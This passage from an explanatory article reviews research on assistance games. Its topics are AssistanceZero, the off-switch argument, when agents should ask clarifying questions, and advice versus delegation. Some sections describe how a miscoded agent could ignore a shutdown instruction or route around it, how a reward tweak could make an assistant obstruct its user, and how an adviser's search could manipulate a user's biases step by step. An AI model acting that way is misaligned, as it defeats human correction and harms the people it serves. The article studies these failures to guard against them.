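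An assistant trained with the basic form of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built none of the house. After much tuning, it built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place hardly any.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location in the house and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising moves and estimates how well the building will go from there. A search procedure then simulates sequences of moves and scores them against the predicted house. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

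The assistant trains with simulated people, so the simulations have to behave like real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Two that simply pursued the goal finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Three that imitated recordings of five people predicted single moves well but worked too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best simulations combined imitation with planning, and the one the team chose finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that real people finished.

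The team used that simulation to compare AssistanceZero with supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that has learned to predict builders' moves and trains it further on recordings of an expert human assistant. Then 16 people each built a house four times, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They did not know which assistant was which, and they rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

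| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When the assistant had built a wall too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

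This is good evidence that an agent can learn a complicated goal from behaviour while it works. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, since the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, partly because people would have had to rate single moves. More than half of the assistant's moves are steps from one place to another, and nobody can say whether a step to the left was helpful. The organiser has the same trouble judging the deposit. Mistakes are also easier to undo in Minecraft than in organising a conference, because a player can remove a wrong block. Applying Laidlaw and colleagues' own method to language models is so far only a proposal.

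### Does uncertainty make an agent defer?

The experiment tested whether the assistant helped, and nobody tried to switch it off. The claim that such an agent would also let itself be stopped rests on the off-switch argument, which needs five premises:

1. The agent's only aim is to get the person what she wants.
2. It is unsure what that is, and the truth is among the possibilities it considers.
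3. If she stops it, that is evidence that she doesn't want the action.
4. It is still unsure at the moment she might stop it.
5. She can see what she needs to see to judge the action.

If all five hold, allowing her to stop it serves the agent's own aim, and obedience needs no separate rule.

A designer can write the first premise into a game, but not directly into a neural network. Training selects a network that scores well, and the network may do so without reasoning about anyone's wishes. Small changes in the score can also change the assistant's incentives. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that this might give the assistant a reason to keep the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Training on the shared reward removes that particular incentive.

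### When the true goal is not among the possibilities

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges the second premise with an example of a programming error. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one agent out of ten, a sign error turns the formula into 2 + 52θ. That agent values the risky action at 2 or 54, more than 1 either way, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, the result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5. The other outcomes are worth at most 2 each and can't make up for this, so the person loses on average whatever she orders. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

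The agent also cannot learn the true goal if it makes a subtler error, such as using a list of features that leaves out promises, like the one in the previous section.

Carey argues against fixing this by giving the agent more possibilities to consider, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. He prefers a shutdown that depends on one small, verified piece of code. In his example, requiring the agent to obey the shutdown instruction raises the average to 0.9, but the average becomes negative again if the faulty agent can take a route on which the instruction never reaches it.

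Two recent papers look for a better rule. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the shutdown instruction priority over any gain on the task, however large. They concede that this would be hard to learn from preference data. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses Carey's detour by requiring that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. The requirement applies only in specified circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable at different times. For example, an agent that has cancelled the speakers' old flights but not yet booked new ones should probably book them before it stops.

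### A preference or a mistake

When the organiser blocks a payment, she may not want the hall, or she may want it and be making a mistake. The third premise assumes that the agent can tell which. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the agent can't tell from her behaviour alone, even if it knows what she would do in every situation.

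Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the reasoning and bias that turn her goals into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as the trivial one that produces π whatever the goals are. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "She wants nothing and just behaves this way" is about as simple as an explanation can be. And if some pair (p, R) fits, so does the pair (−p, −R), which is hardly more complicated and describes a person who has the opposite goals and plans against them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that any realistic account of a person is more complicated than these absurd ones.

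In the deposit example, the agent starts with a probability of 0.60 that paying is good, and she says stop. The agent lowers that probability to 0.14 if it assumes she errs one time in ten, but raises it to 0.93 if it assumes she errs nine times in ten.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that the agent needs some normative assumptions, or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The result is less bleak than it sounds, because even the assumption that people usually mean what they say rules out the perverse planner. But a designer has to choose the assumptions and can't leave them to the data. Laidlaw and colleagues could check their simulated people in Minecraft against the blueprint, but no one has an equivalent record of what the organiser wants.

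### An agent that has become sure

Over a long task, the agent gathers evidence and becomes less uncertain. When it thinks the deposit is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth 9.9. The incentive to wait has fallen from 4 to 0.1, and it disappears if the person errs more than 1% of the time.

An agent's confidence about its user's goal does little harm if it is justified. The danger is an agent that is confident and wrong, which a designer might try to prevent by keeping the agent permanently uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that, in the off-switch game, an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more damage the more actions the agent has to choose from. Agents that carry out tasks have a great many possible actions, so it is better to aim for accurate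 confidence.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a person sometimes makes mistakes, an agent will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A reward model that outputs a single score for each action doesn't do this. They also show that a person who has to choose between options she can't rank will look irrational, because she may choose differently next time. The agent would then overestimate how error-prone she is (e) and defer to her less. This is a practical reason to let the organiser answer "I can't choose".

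### What each of them can see

The fifth premise can fail even when the person never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

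| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives her an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, it bypasses her half the time, but her average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

One response is for the agent to tell the person what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can tell her everything it has observed, she can make every decision without making the outcome worse. But they also found games in which the agent defers less with a limited channel than with none, and others in which giving the person more information makes it defer less. A summary of several hundred actions is a limited channel. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down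 when it should, but one of the conditions is that the agent knows what the person has observed.

The agent in the file example is working correctly, because the payoffs give no weight to whether the user is asked. If she minds the agent acting without asking, θ has to include that. Once each unasked action reduces her payoff by more than 1 point, the agent does best to throw old code away and ask her about new code, which brings the average down to 1.25.

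## When to ask during a task

In the off-switch game, the agent has one chance to consult the person. In a long task it can ask at any step, and the same question may be worth a lot before a payment and nothing after it. To compare these moments, the agent can put a number on the value of information, the average gain from having the answer to a question q before it chooses:

VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

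The sum runs over the possible answers y, and each maximum is over the actions a that the agent could take.

Suppose the agent has found two venues for the conference. The organiser wants low cost with probability 0.6 and quiet with probability 0.4, and the venues would be worth this much to her:

| | If she wants low cost | If she wants quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap venue | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
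| Quiet venue | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

If the agent has to choose now, it books the quiet venue, which has an expected value of 6.4. She is more likely to want low cost, but wrongly booking the quiet venue is the less serious mistake. If the agent asks first, it books whichever venue she prefers, which is worth 10 in either case. Asking is therefore worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6. If she answered wrongly one time in five, perhaps because she misread the question, asking would be worth 2.1.

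A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does. If the agent would book the same venue whether or not the user likes modern architecture, asking about it has no value. An answer can't have negative value, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't heard it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, provided the answer changes only what the agent knows and not what it can do. Under those conditions, the only drawback of a question is the time and effort it takes.

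### How a deposit lowers the value of an answer

Suppose the agent books the quiet venue without asking, pays the deposit, and only then considers asking whether she would have preferred the cheap one. Switching now reduces the value of the outcome by 5. If she wants low cost, switching gives 10 − 5 = 5, only 1 more than the 4 from staying with the quiet venue. Once the invitations have gone out, the reduction is 7 and switching would give only 3, so the agent keeps the quiet venue whatever she answers.

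| When the agent asks | Cost of switching | Value of the answer | After subtracting 1 for the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it books | 0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| After the deposit | 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| After the invitations | 7 | 0 | −1 |

With an interruption cost of 1, the question pays only while switching costs less than about 4.3.

The best time to ask is just before the first step that would be hard to reverse, rather than at the very start, as long as the agent can recognise that step. While comparing venues, the agent may find an old email in which she complains about noise, and then it wouldn't need to ask. If there is an even chance of finding one, asking at once always interrupts her, while waiting until just before the deposit interrupts her only half the time and loses nothing.

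Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, turn the effect of the deposit into a general bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the commitment, the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. In the conference example, two of the agent's first three actions, the choice of venue and the deposit, depend on what the organiser wants, while the comparison of venues doesn't. C is therefore 2/3, and the value of the question is at most 3.6 · 1/3 = 1.2. Its actual value, 0.6, is below this limit.

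The bound assumes that nobody can undo the actions that depend on the missing fact. If the deposit were refundable, the question would still be worth 3.6, three times the bound. The formula also gives a click the same weight as a payment. If the agent then took three actions unrelated to the venue, C would fall to 1/3 and the bound would double to 2.4, although the deposit would be no easier to recover. An agent that used commitment to time its questions would have to weight each action by how hard it is to reverse.

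As a rough picture, though, the bound gives testable predictions. Gulati and colleagues expected the value of supplying a missing goal to fall quickly, because almost every later action depends on the goal. They expected the value of supplying missing inputs, such as which file holds the data, to fall gradually, because an agent can find some of them by looking around. They thought a constraint supplied late might even do harm, because the agent would have to rework what it had already finished.

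### Supplying the missing fact at different moments

To separate the timing of an answer from the agent's skill at asking, Gulati and colleagues took away the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing fact themselves. They used 84 variants of tasks from which someone had removed a piece of the instructions. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- MCP-Atlas, where agents use software tools over 6 to 20 actions;
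- TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work in a company over 6 to 49 actions;
- SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real code over 1 to 121 actions.

Each agent ran three times under each of seven conditions. In one, it got the full instructions, and in another, it never got the missing fact. In the other five, it got the fact in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. With three or four models per benchmark, this came to 6,048 runs.

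The score is the share of pairs of task and model in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing fact | Pairs | Never supplied | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
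| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The first row shows the clearest effect. An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through the run did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 30%, about three quarters of the benefit of learning the goal was gone, and by 70% all of it was. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but didn't name a format, and the three models chose JSON, which is meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of them had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

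Inputs lost their value more slowly on MCP-Atlas, as predicted. The constraint results there can't be used to judge timing, because even full instructions didn't improve the score. TheAgentCompany was too hard to be informative. Agents with full instructions succeeded in at most 29% of pairs, goal information made no reliable difference at any time, and no agent solved a task with a missing constraint.

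Agents also wasted more work when they got information late. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in a fully informed run rose from 0% when the agent got the fact 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it got the fact 90% of the way through. This overstates the loss, since an agent may learn something useful from searching a database.

### A summary that goes further than the results

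In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues claim that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. Their own results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a constraint 90% of the way through the task still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. Of the 22 scores for facts supplied at 70% or 90%, across all benchmarks and kinds of information, 12 are higher than the score for never supplying the fact, four are equal to it and six are lower. This count includes background knowledge, which the table above leaves out.

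Most of the six are also too close to the baseline to mean much. The two for goals on MCP-Atlas are 0.39, against a baseline of 0.40. Among the larger drops, the one with the most data is for inputs on MCP-Atlas, from 0.33 to 0.25, which is about two of 28 pairs. In theory there should be no drop, because an agent can ignore a late answer, but a language model may fail to do so. In one task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they converted what they had already written.

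All the groups are small, and the same task counts once for each model that attempted it. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints without which the task fails, and only when the answer came within the first 30% of the run. With so few pairs, this is weak evidence that later answers are useless. On SWE-Bench Pro, several scores were higher when a fact arrived late than with full instructions, probably by chance or because a separate message is harder to overlook than a phrase in a long prompt.

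It is also unclear how the 10% mark would apply to longer tasks. In the short MCP-Atlas tasks, it fell at the first or second action. In a task of 300 actions, it would fall at the thirtieth, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent would still have time to change course by then. It is safer for an agent to check the goal within its first few actions, as Gulati and colleagues also recommend. Their paper is a preprint, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2).

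### When the models chose the moment

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues gave three of the models a tool for asking the user questions and let them decide when to use it. Each model ran 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with missing information. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that critical information might be absent and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average moment of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
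|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

The most striking result is that, even with an explicit warning, one model never asked a question and another asked in less than a quarter of the sessions. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every session had a gap in its instructions, so asking in half of them isn't obviously excessive. Still, some of the gaps were harmless, and GPT-5.2 often asked more than once.

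When the models asked, they usually asked near the middle of the task, when a question about the goal had already lost most of its value on MCP-Atlas. The paper places both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 within the useful period for questions about inputs, so its abstract goes too far in concluding that no model asks at the best time for any kind of information. The estimate of the best time for a goal question also comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked later and less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often, which may mean that it asked better questions or just that it was better at the tasks.

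### Comparing a question with acting now

A prompt that tells a model to ask when something is missing leaves it to guess whether the answer is worth having. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the model estimate this instead. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training and works out two values at every turn:

V_act = expected reward of acting now − cost of the action

V_ask = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and the answer

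The agent asks only if V_ask is larger. It can't list every possible wish, so it estimates both values from a small sample. In the question-answering experiment described below, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
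2. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question, it imagines the reply of a user with each of the five wishes.
3. After every imagined reply, it revises the probabilities, drafts a new response and scores the draft against the hypotheses.
4. It averages these scores, subtracts the cost of the exchange and compares the best question with responding at once.

The user sets the penalty for message length by saying how many words she is willing to read and write per message. The penalty is zero up to that limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit.

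If the user can still correct the agent after it acts, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to V_act. The conference agent could place a hold on the cheap venue that is free to make and cancel, then tell the organiser, who can object or say nothing. Like a question, this lets her correct the agent, but it spares her an interruption if the agent has guessed right. The agent has more reason to ask before making a non-refundable payment, because she can't reverse it afterwards.

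Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. They compared it with a version that asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, while that version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. Once users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, and every other method needed more. REVOIR reduced effort more than it improved accuracy. With corrections allowed, the uncertainty-reducing version scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57) but took 6.9 questions and corrections to REVOIR's 3.6.

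The second test is closer to a long task. In ADAPT, a text-based simulation of a kitchen, an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52% of the preferences, about as many as an agent that always asks, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When it could read examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59%. A model that other researchers had trained to ask good questions in ADAPT satisfied 44% and asked about five times as often. The examples probably account for REVOIR's lead over the agent that always asks, so the comparison without them is a better test of how well REVOIR picks its questions.

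On the factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked clarifying questions at any reasoning effort above the low setting, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

In ADAPT, REVOIR asks all its questions before the agent starts cooking. That suits questions about the goal, which seem to lose their value fastest, but not questions that come up during the work. If the organiser's preferred caterer cancels in step eight, the agent needs to ask then. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't designed to mix questions freely with actions, and no real users took part in the main tests.

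REVOIR also evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a lakeside hall is worth 10 to the organiser if she wants quiet and her guests can all drive there, and 0 otherwise. Each condition independently has an even chance of holding, and a hall in town is worth 6 either way. Learning that either condition holds raises the lakeside hall's expected value from 2.5 to 5, which is still less than 6, so neither question seems worth asking on its own. With both answers, the agent would book the lakeside hall a quarter of the time and reach 7 on average, a gain of 1 over always booking the hall in town.

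### Questions that pay off later

A similar mistake occurs when an answer would help a little with each of many decisions. Say the effort of explaining how much extra she would pay for refundable bookings counts as a loss of 1 to the organiser, and knowing this improves each of four bookings by 0.4. An agent that considers only the next booking will skip the question all four times, although the answer would have been worth 1.6 in total.

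Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study this problem for agents that serve the same user over a series of separate tasks, such as booking flights and restaurants. They value a missing preference m by what it adds to all the tasks still to come:

value of asking = E[Σ ΔU(τ_k; m)] − C(m)

Here ΔU(τ_k; m) is how much knowing m improves the result of task k, and C(m) covers the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something personal. The user takes on this effort and risk once, while the benefit adds up across tasks.

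To estimate the sum, their method, active preference acquisition, has a language model choose up to ten missing preferences from a catalogue and estimate how often each type of task will come up. For each preference, the program that chooses among the options solves three sample tasks of each type, with and without the answer, and measures the difference. The benefit is this difference times the expected number of tasks. The agent asks first about the preference with the most value per unit of effort, recalculates after each answer, and stops when no question is worth the effort or it has reached its limit for that session.

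Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 artificial users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them hidden. The results over ten tasks, each worth at most 1, were:

| Method | Questions per user | Total value of the tasks | After subtracting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Count only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Active preference acquisition | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
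| Perfect knowledge of the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything was worse than never asking. Active preference acquisition did slightly better than the method that accounts for only the current task, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06).

As the theory predicts, the difference was larger for users with preferences that were worth asking about only when their benefit was added up over several tasks. Such preferences made up about a third of those worth asking about over 20 tasks (198 of 576). The method that counts only the current task learned 5% of them, and active preference acquisition learned 80%. For these users, active preference acquisition scored 0.26 higher after subtracting the penalty for asking, a significant difference.

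Active preference acquisition asks too many questions. Nearly 39% of its questions over ten tasks never improved a result, and the method with perfect knowledge did better while learning only 45% of the preferences. That method also never asked about a preference before a task needed it. It was set up to wait whenever waiting made no difference, but the result still suggests that the gain comes from counting an answer's future uses, and that the agent can wait to ask until the answer first matters.

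The weak point is predicting future tasks. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a paper on the same problem, points out that the agent can't know which tasks will come, and that the current task doesn't reveal which facts will matter later. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the language model's forecast worked no better than assuming all types of task were equally likely. Prediction is easier for an agent with a single long task, because its plan lists the later steps. The organiser's agent, for example, knows from the start that it will have to book travel, rooms and catering. But it has less freedom to wait, because a wrong first booking may restrict the others.

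### How often an agent must ask to avoid irreversible harm

All of these methods calculate the value of a question from the agent's own beliefs. If the agent has never considered that the organiser might have promised the catering to a local firm, it will see no value in asking about caterers. The agent could instead ask whenever the situation is unfamiliar, even if it can't imagine an answer that would change its mind.

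Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how many questions an agent must ask to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Their agent faces a new situation at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor. It can assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

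The first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the agent asks in a shrinking share of them, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and asking a question in one region gives the agent no information about the right action in another. If the agent takes a million steps across 20,000 regions and asks 1,000 questions, it asks nothing in at least 95% of the regions. It can only guess between two actions in those regions, so it guesses wrong about 475,000 times. With the constants that Plaut and colleagues allow, each wrong guess can carry an average risk of only 1 in 80,000, but that many wrong guesses leave the agent a 0.3% chance of finishing without a catastrophe.

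Gulati and colleagues cite only this half of the paper, as proof that an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. The other half shows that the agent can gradually stop asking if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples. A single spending limit is simple enough, as long as nobody picks situations to trip the agent up. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's choices. The agent asks at random now and then to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The weights keep mistakes rare and the distance check keeps them small, so both the total risk added by the agent and the share of steps with a question fall towards zero as the task gets longer.

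Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to Markov decision processes in which an action can close off some states for good, as a lost deposit does. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't score well by making the best of what is left. The number of questions and the loss of reward both grow no faster than about

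T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. This is less than T, but often only just. If one ignores the constants, a million steps with one feature need about 32,000 questions, or 3% of the steps. With ten features the figure is about 530,000, more than half. Plaut and colleagues say themselves that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which no existing method can do.

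The bounds cover the number of questions but not the burden of answering them, and they assume that the mentor's advice stays equally good however often the agent asks. An organiser who had to answer at every second step would soon approve things without reading them. The number of questions is large because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to ask about every kind of situation. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it a set of recorded examples first. For the organiser, these could be the bookings and emails from conferences she has already run.

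## Giving advice compared with taking over the task

In the calculations about when to ask, the agent does the work and the organiser answers its questions. She can also organise the conference herself, with the agent suggesting what to do next.

What separates advice from delegation is who makes an action take effect. If the agent writes an email to the caterer and the organiser presses "send", the agent has given advice. If she has told it to deal with the caterer and it sends the email itself, she has delegated. The email may be the same in both cases, word for word. In a Markov decision process, an agent with delegated authority moves the task to its next state directly, with probability P(s′ | s, a). When it only advises, its suggestion a′ has to pass through her:

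P(s′ | s, a′) = Σ P(a | s, a′) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here P(a | s, a′) is the probability that she does a after hearing a′, and the sum runs over everything she might do.

Some products let the user choose how much of a task to hand over. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) note in *Choose Your Agent* that coding agents such as Claude Code can plan without acting, ask before each edit, or edit files automatically.

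### Why advice seems safe

Suppose the organiser would choose x₀ on her own and the agent suggests x̂. If she always takes the better of the two, she gets max(U(x̂), U(x₀)), which is at least U(x₀). If the suggestion is bad, she loses only the time spent reading it, whereas an agent with delegated authority would have carried it out.

An adviser can also be bolder because the person can stop a bad action, which is also why the agent in the off-switch game gained by waiting. The adviser can suggest moving the conference into a tent by the lake even if she will probably dislike the idea, because she will follow the suggestion only if it suits her. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) also argue in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* that an agent acting while unsure of the person's goal has to be more cautious than one giving advice.

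The argument assumes that the user recognises bad advice and can easily refuse it, that nothing irreversible happens before she answers, and that the adviser doesn't exploit her biases. All four conditions are harder to meet in a long task.

She may fail to recognise bad advice because the value of a step depends on the steps after it. Suppose the agent suggests a hall that costs 1,000 euros less than the one she had in mind, and she agrees. The hotels near that hall turn out to be expensive, and the rooms cost 1,500 euros more than they would have with her original choice. She agrees again when the agent suggests the cheapest of those hotels, and by then that is the right choice. Each suggestion looked better than her own idea when she accepted it, but she has lost 500 euros overall. To avoid such losses, she would have to judge each suggestion by how it affects the rest of the task.

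Refusing a suggestion is also harder when the user has a task to finish. Someone who refuses a recommended film is no worse off, but an organiser who refuses a suggestion about booking a caterer still has to book one and work out how. Reading suggestions takes time whether or not she accepts them. At 20 seconds each, 300 suggestions take 100 minutes, and a tired reader may start accepting them unread.

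Waiting for her answer can also do permanent damage. If the hold on the best hall expires on Friday and the agent's suggestion to pay reaches her on Saturday, she loses the hall, even though the agent did nothing without permission. Here x₀ got worse before the suggestion reached her, and she would have done better to delegate the payment.

Whether an adviser could exploit a person's biases depends on how much it knows about them. Unfortunately, it needs to know quite a lot about them to be useful.

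### Advising someone with unknown goals and biases

De Peuter and Kaski designed AI-Advised Decision-making (AIAD), in which an assistant advises a person who can't spell out her goal and is unaware of her own biases. The assistant is given the possible actions and their effects, but not θ, which again stands for what the person wants, or η, which stands for her biases. It therefore keeps a joint belief about θ and η, whereas most assistance games take the biases as known.

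To interpret her reactions, the assistant needs a model of how she responds to advice. In the model that De Peuter and Kaski use, she first thinks of an action a herself, and the better an action seems to her, the more likely she is to think of it. Then she compares it with the suggestion a′ and switches with probability

P(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Q(a) is how good action a seems to her, including what she expects to follow from it, and β is how reliably she picks the better of two actions. If β is 1, she adopts a suggestion that seems 2 points better than her own idea 88% of the time, and one that seems 2 points worse 12% of the time. Q reflects her biases because she estimates it from her own understanding of the task, which may be mistaken.

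After each of her actions, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. A refusal can mean that she doesn't want the thing or that a bias stopped her from considering it. Suppose a woman is planning a day of sightseeing, and the assistant suggests a museum two kilometres from her route. She refuses. It then suggests a museum just round the corner from the route, and she accepts. With some invented probabilities, the update looks like this:

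| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance she refuses the distant museum | Chance she accepts the near one | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes museums, never makes detours | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Likes museums, will make detours | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Dislikes museums, never makes detours | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Dislikes museums, will make detours | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

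The assistant now assigns a probability of 0.83 to her liking museums. If it had never considered that she might avoid detours, the refusal would have lowered that probability to 0.18, and the acceptance would have raised it only to 0.64. It can distinguish a dislike of museums from a tendency to avoid detours because the designer specified which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning both the goal and the biases from behaviour alone.

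To choose its next suggestion, the assistant simulates the rest of the task many times. For each simulation, it draws one possible person, with particular wishes and biases, from its current belief. The assistant makes suggestions, the simulated person reacts to each one, and the assistant scores the outcome by that person's wishes. The simulations form a tree in which each branch is a sequence of suggestions and reactions, and the search spends more time on branches that have scored well. This is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing out what might follow. The assistant needs no separate rule for gathering information. If different kinds of people would react differently to a suggestion, their reactions help the assistant give better advice later, which raises the suggestion's score.

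The same search could find ways to manipulate her. If she won't consider a stop more than 500 metres from her route, she might still accept a chain of nearer stops, each bringing the route a little closer to the distant museum, until the museum is also within 500 metres. This helps her past a bias if the assistant is right that she would love the museum, but if it is wrong, it has talked her into a place she would have refused, with her agreement at every step. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of a person might exploit that person's biases to weaken their control.

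### Two simulations

De Peuter and Kaski compared pure advice with several kinds of automation. One watched the simulated person work alone for a while, inferred her goal and biases, and then took over. Another acted by default but handed control back to her for a step when it was too uncertain. They also built a hybrid version of AIAD that could either suggest an action or carry it out.

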